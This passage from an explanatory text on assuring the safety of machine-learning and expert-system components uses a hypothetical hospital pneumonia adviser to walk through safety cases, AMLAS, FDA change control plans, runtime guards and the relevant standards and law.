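A change in the death rate takes longer to detect because deaths are rare. R1 covers about 67 patients a month, of whom 5%, or between three and four, normally die. If the hospital investigated whenever seven or more died in a month, it would investigate in about one month in 20 even if nothing had changed. If the death rate doubled, there would still be only about a 50% chance of an investigation in any given month. The hospital also has to follow up patients it sends home.

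### Planned changes under FDA guidance

Regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to update an approved medical device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the application for the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

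The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a first final version in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The current version followed in August 2025. The guidance covers the agency's three main routes to market for devices. It is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes. It also explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

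In February 2020, before any of these documents appeared, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. The manufacturer's submission included a plan for future modifications.

If the pneumonia adviser were a regulated device, its manufacturer might plan to recalculate R1's blood pressure cut-off each year. The plan could keep the cut-off between 90 and 100 and require a regression test and new proofs of S1 to S3 before each release. A plan that covered the exception for weakened immune systems would be much harder to write, because nobody had thought of those patients until the adviser made a mistake with one of them.

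## Building and judging the safety case

By the time the hypothetical adviser is ready for use on a ward, the hospital has hazard analysis records, solver proofs, physicians' notes on each rule, test results and a monitor. None of these shows on its own that the adviser is safe enough to use. The safety case is an argument from all of them to that conclusion, set out so that an outsider can dispute specific claims.

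### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence or smaller claims to the claim they support.

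For example, the hospital might claim that the adviser never classes a patient with low blood pressure as low risk, and offer a solver's report as evidence. The argument is that the solver searched every possible record, and that its description of the rules and inference engine matches the software on the ward. If the ward is still running last month's rules, the claim can be false even though the report is genuine. The argument is the easiest part to leave unwritten because it seems obvious to the system's builders.

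In a safety case, smaller claims support larger ones, up to a top claim about the whole system. Many engineers draw these claims as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate shapes for claims, context, assumptions and evidence.

Assumptions need as much scrutiny as claims. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes a safety requirement as a contract:

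for every input i, if A(i) then G(i, M(i))

Here M(i) is the system's output for input i, A is a set of assumptions about the input and the surroundings, and G is the guarantee that the output must meet. Builders can rarely prove this for every input of a realistic learned system, so they aim to show instead that

(share of cases that meet both A and G) / (share of cases that meet A) ≥ AC

where AC is the lowest acceptable value.

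A convenient assumption can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have weakened immune systems, and that the adviser wrongly gives a low class to 15 of them and to 5 of the other 980. It meets its guarantee for 980 of 1,000 patients, or 98.0%. If the hospital assumes that every patient has a healthy immune system, the figure rises to 975 of 980, or 99.5%, although the adviser has not changed. The assumption is legitimate only if the hospital keeps patients with weakened immune systems away from the adviser, and the safety case also needs evidence that it does.

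Safety cases come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers work from precise specifications. Lee and colleagues explain that modern AI fits this tradition badly because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. A fixed file of rules avoids both problems, but the adviser would have both if it used a supplier's language model to look for chemotherapy in patients' notes.

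Many AI systems also work on problems that have no agreed correct answers, so their builders argue that the systems are no worse than what they replace. The hospital could do the same by comparing the adviser with doctors who decide without it. But perhaps nobody has measured how safe those doctors' decisions are, in which case the hospital would have to do so first.

### Arguing from process and from behaviour

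A safety case can argue from the process that the builders followed or from the behaviour of what they built. For example, "Two physicians reviewed every rule" describes a process, while "No record with low blood pressure is classed as low risk" describes behaviour. Kurd, Kelly and Austin, who proposed the safety cycle for hybrid networks, considered process arguments weak. They criticised earlier certification requirements for neural networks that covered team management and coding practice without explaining how these made the network's answers safer. The invented hospital could have followed a respectable procedure in full and still ended up with R2, the learned rule that classes asthmatics with low blood pressure as low risk.

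Evidence about a system's behaviour often depends on how the system was developed and tested. A perfect test score is weak evidence if the developers had already seen the test cases. The results file won't show whether they had, so the assessor needs a record of who had access to the cases.

The learning process can also affect behaviour in ways that a single test would miss. Ladkin cites work by Ross Anderson's group, which found neural networks whose decisions depended on the order of the training data. If the hospital shuffles its records, retrains the system and gets different advice for some patients, it has no good reason to prefer either version's advice.

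### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents a method from the University of York that combines both kinds of argument. The method is mainly for components trained on labelled examples before use. Each stage adds part of the argument to the safety case, and the documents that support it.

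| Stage | What the team must produce | Example for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component, based on the hazards of the whole system | Do not call a patient with failing circulation low risk |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and a check that they match the intent | No low class when systolic pressure is below 90 |
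| 3. Data | Data requirements with a justification; separate data for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team obtained and altered the data; validation results | Records that include patients whom doctors sent home |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and the internal test results | The learned rules and the reason for the 10% threshold |
| 5. Verification | Results for every safety requirement, and a log showing that the verification data stayed hidden from the developers | Solver proofs and tests on fresh patients |
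| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors, and test results for the complete system | A pressure of 80 typed as 120, and a trial on one ward |

Much can go wrong in translating safety requirements between stages 1 and 2. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians near a crossing when it is 50 metres away. For the learned component, this becomes a requirement that every box it draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. A detector that drew no boxes would meet this requirement but fail a separate one, that the component detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. To check such translations, domain experts review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and watch for accidents.

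In stage 3, the team judges its data by relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Completeness quickly becomes unmanageable. A program that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction has 16,856 combinations to cover. The team must find the combinations that have no data and explain why they do not matter. As an example of poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. On accuracy, they cite a study in which a model made 30% fewer errors when three eye specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote.

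The log of changes to the data can reveal dangerous choices. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a team that estimates missing blood pressures from the patients' ages. That may be acceptable for training a model of heart disease. If the pneumonia adviser did the same on the ward, it would replace a missing measurement with a plausible number, and constraint S3, which forbids a class when a measurement is missing, would never apply.

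The people who collect the verification data in stage 5 should try to make the model fail, and they must not show the developers what they find. Otherwise the developers may correct those cases without correcting the general fault. When a requirement fails, the team returns to an earlier stage. The team also repeats stage 6 for every update.

AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements given to the learned component are correct, and leaves their justification to the safety case for the whole system. That works for a car maker with a separate safety department, but a hospital may have only one team and one document, so nobody may examine the assumption. Burton calls it essential to argue that the requirements have no significant gaps, but he does not develop such an argument.

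### Four criteria for a neural network

Kurd, Kelly and Austin wrote their criteria for the network itself. They reviewed the ways in which a network can fail, such as a weight with a wrong value or an output that jumps between similar inputs, and concluded that a safety case must establish four things:

- Safe mapping: the network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it, and engineers have dealt with the hazards in that function.
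- Predictable behaviour under learning: an answer that was safe before further training remains safe afterwards.
- Tolerance of faulty inputs: a wrong or unfamiliar input still leads to a safe answer.
- No hazardous outputs: the network produces nothing dangerous, whatever the input and whatever faults it contains.

The adviser could fail all four. R2 was an unsafe mapping, retraining could bring it back, and a mistyped blood pressure could hide the danger a patient is in. Even the monitor cannot stop every hazardous output, because whether "low risk" is hazardous depends on the patient's actual condition, not only on the record.

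Kurd, Kelly and Austin accepted output limits as evidence for the last criterion because these limits work without any knowledge of the network's interior. Most of the other criteria require analysis of that interior, and the three researchers chose hybrid networks for that purpose.

### A safety case for the invented adviser

Suppose the monitor is running and the physicians have replaced R2 and R3 with the rule that low pressure means high risk. They have also added the exception for patients with weakened immune systems and a constraint that these patients are never classed as low risk. The hospital's top claim is that the adviser is safe enough to help doctors in its emergency department decide which adults with pneumonia to admit. Eight smaller claims support it.

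| Claim | Evidence the hospital needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The constraints cover the hazards that matter (**weakest link**) | Hazard analyses by two independent teams, and incident reports from similar systems |
| 2. The formal constraints mean what the clinicians intended | The clinicians' review, and a proof that fails when an engineer puts R2 back |
| 3. The rules and the inference engine meet the constraints for every possible record | Proofs from two independently written solvers |
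| 4. No rule relies on treatment that the adviser could take away | Physicians' notes on each rule, and data on the treatment its patients received |
| 5. The adviser wrongly gives a low class to fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients | 2,995 fresh cases without a failure |
| 6. The record matches the patient | Readings taken directly from the measuring device, and an audit of typed entries |
| 7. When the monitor blocks an answer, a doctor assesses the patient without it | Trials with deliberately wrong answers |
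| 8. Claims 1 to 7 remain true as the rules and the patients change | Repeated proofs, regression tests and monthly checks of the data |

With its present rules, the adviser would almost certainly fail claim 5. R1 still doesn't use breathing or oxygen, and 5% of the recorded patients without low blood pressure died, while the clinicians on the real pneumonia project would accept only about 1% in a low-risk group. The hospital would have to learn new rules that also use breathing and oxygen, then test them on fresh cases. Drafting the safety case early would let the hospital discover this before paying physicians to judge thousands of records.

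Claim 5 can at least be tested, but no test can settle claim 1. The adviser's history gives little reason for confidence in claim 1. The original constraints overlooked patients on chemotherapy, and they still permit a low class for someone who is struggling to breathe. The proofs behind claim 3 cannot reveal such gaps, because the solver checks only the constraints it receives. Random test cases can reveal them only when the overlooked group is common enough to appear in the sample.

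Suppose, for example, that the hospital is 70% sure of claim 1 and 99% sure of each of the others, and that its doubts are independent. It is then only 0.70 × 0.99⁷, or 65%, sure that all eight hold. Removing every doubt about the other seven would increase this to 70%. Becoming 90% sure of claim 1 would increase it to 84%, so more solver runs would be a poor use of the hospital's money.

If two teams search for hazards separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose one team lists 12 hazards and the other 10, with 8 on both lists, so that they have found 14 between them. If the teams' discoveries are independent and all hazards are equally easy to find, the total is about 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, so they have missed about one. The true total is probably higher, because clinicians with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

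The second team should therefore use a different method as well. STPA, for example, is a hazard analysis that includes the people and organisations around a system. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to a learned system for monitoring prescription drugs and found hazards that nobody had recognised. An STPA of the adviser might reveal that an insurer could use a low class to refuse payment for a bed.

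The hospital can also collect evidence for claim 1 once the adviser is in use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements that warn of trouble before anyone is harmed. A self-driving car might record how often it passes within a metre of a pedestrian. The hospital might count how often doctors admit patients whom the adviser classed as low risk. If many of those patients have something in common, such as a recent transplant, the hazard analysis has probably missed a group.

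### Three positions on what to trust

Engineers disagree about whether evidence of this kind can ever justify relying on a learned component. AMLAS is based on the view that it can, if the evidence is structured well enough. In support, Burton points out that most safety assurance already infers safety from evidence about design and performance, because nobody can examine every situation a system will meet. Structured evidence may also be the only option for a component such as the X-ray network, since readable rules cannot replace it and a simple guard cannot check it.

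Bloomfield and Rushby reply that high confidence requires an understanding of how a component works, which engineers do not have for large networks. They add that work on making AI trustworthy often fails to assess the possible harms realistically. This second criticism applies less to AMLAS than to most methods, because AMLAS starts from the hazards of the whole system. It also lets engineers set less strict requirements for the learned component when a conventional one backs it up, and it requires the system to remain acceptably safe when the model makes the errors they expect. But a team can produce every document in the table and still have poor evidence. Hawkins and colleagues leave domain experts and regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the quality of the case depends on how strict they are.

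Others would base safety on knowledge that people can read and check. Caruana's team took this position when it declined to use its neural network on pneumonia patients. A physician can question R2 within a minute of seeing it, but the same pattern in a neural network may stay hidden until someone dies. Ladkin supports this position from an engineering perspective. He thinks standard verification and validation mostly work for software based on symbolic AI, which includes expert systems, but not for software based on machine learning. Even Hawkins and colleagues suggest that decision trees may suit medical problems with few measurements better than neural networks do.

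The main objection comes from experience with expert systems. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete together, and they count this among the reasons such systems fell out of favour. Modern solvers have weakened the objection because they can find contradictions among thousands of rules. But Bloomfield and Rushby also note that valid deduction from false assumptions about the world still gives wrong answers, and solvers cannot check whether those assumptions are true.

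The adviser also fits awkwardly into Ladkin's division, because its rules are both symbolic and learned. An engineer can verify R2 against a specification as easily as a rule that a physician dictated. But to validate it, she needs to know why those 30 asthmatics survived, which she can't learn from the rule. Readable rules therefore make verification much easier, but they help with validation only if the reader knows enough about the patients they were learned from.

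The third position is to guard learned components with simpler ones. In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby urge engineers to pursue "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". With such a guard, the top claim rests mainly on a small program that engineers understand, and it still holds if the learned part performs worse than its tests suggested. An unmanned aircraft, for example, may be safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect the boundary and a conventional guidance system can turn the aircraft back, whatever the learned pilot does. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

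A guard works only if there is something simple to check. Automatic emergency braking can prevent some forward collisions, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. The adviser's monitor had a similar limitation and let most of the fatal errors through.

Perception is even harder. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified guard would have made the same error if it relied on those classifications.

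In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a continuum between their approach and trying to make the learned component itself trustworthy. They accept that statistically valid testing might be enough for some specialised systems that need only modest confidence. The disagreement is therefore sharper for aircraft and self-driving cars than for a system that advises on one hospital ward.

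All three positions depend on claim 1. AMLAS takes the safety requirements as given, a solver checks readable rules against the constraints people have written, and a guard enforces those constraints. Readable rules have one advantage here, because a physician who reads R1 may ask about chemotherapy even if nobody raised it during the hazard analysis.

### What standards and law ask

The main general standard for safety-related electronic systems is IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. It grades safety functions by four integrity levels and recommends against using AI to correct faults at any level but the lowest. Ladkin explains that the standard's techniques do not handle software whose internal structure nobody can analyse. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British professional body, describes the result as a gap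 between AI and conventional good practice, which builders must close with alternative safety arguments. It lists ten subjects for such an argument to cover, including security, human factors and maintenance.

In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It contains guidance but no requirements, although Ladkin warns that courts may still treat it as the profession's view of good practice. ISO and IEC have worked on a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements.

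Ladkin mainly criticizes TR 5469 for describing an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it. The report treats the algorithm as ordinary software that contains little knowledge of the application. Ladkin compares this with an experimental NASA fighter aircraft in which a neural network adjusted the controls so that the pilot could fly normally after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. The network was part of the controller, and a wrong command from it could directly cause an accident. He also complains that the report does not define "model" or "algorithm".

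The picture fits an expert system much better, with the knowledge base as the model and the inference engine as the algorithm. But the order in which the engine selects rules can change the adviser's conclusions, so an assessor should not treat the engine as just a library.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency at first concentrated on machine learning. Its 2023 roadmap added logic- and knowledge-based systems, which include expert systems, and hybrids that combine these with machine learning. In 2024 the agency published detailed guidance on machine learning. In it, the agency asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training and the trained model, because developers cannot trace a network's behaviour to individual requirements as they can with conventional code. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI.

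American law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The exemption does not depend on whether a person or an algorithm wrote a rule. The adviser's X-ray network would not qualify because it analyses images, while its readable rules might meet the review condition. But a doctor who reviewed R2 on the screen would not see that intensive care was behind the pattern it describes.

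The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, and its preamble lists both machine learning and approaches that reason from encoded knowledge. An expert system can therefore fall under the Act even if people wrote every rule. But the preamble also excludes systems that only carry out operations using rules defined solely by people, so whether the Act covers simple rule-based programs is open to dispute.

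For high-risk systems, the Act does treat written and learned knowledge differently. Its data quality duties apply to training, validation and test data if the developer trains a model, but only to test data if there is no trained model. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

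### Questions for an assessor

- Which patients and wards does the top claim cover, and what prevents staff from using the adviser for others?
- Who looked for hazards, and what did the second team find that the first had missed?
- For each constraint, can the builder show a patient to whom it applies and a faulty rule that it catches?
- What treatment did the patients behind each learned rule receive?
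- Who could see the test cases before the final test, and how many versions of the adviser did the builder try?
- Does the advice change if someone shuffles the training records and repeats the learning?
- Who can alter the rules, and how soon would anyone notice an unauthorised change?
- What result would make the hospital switch the adviser off, and who has the authority to do it?
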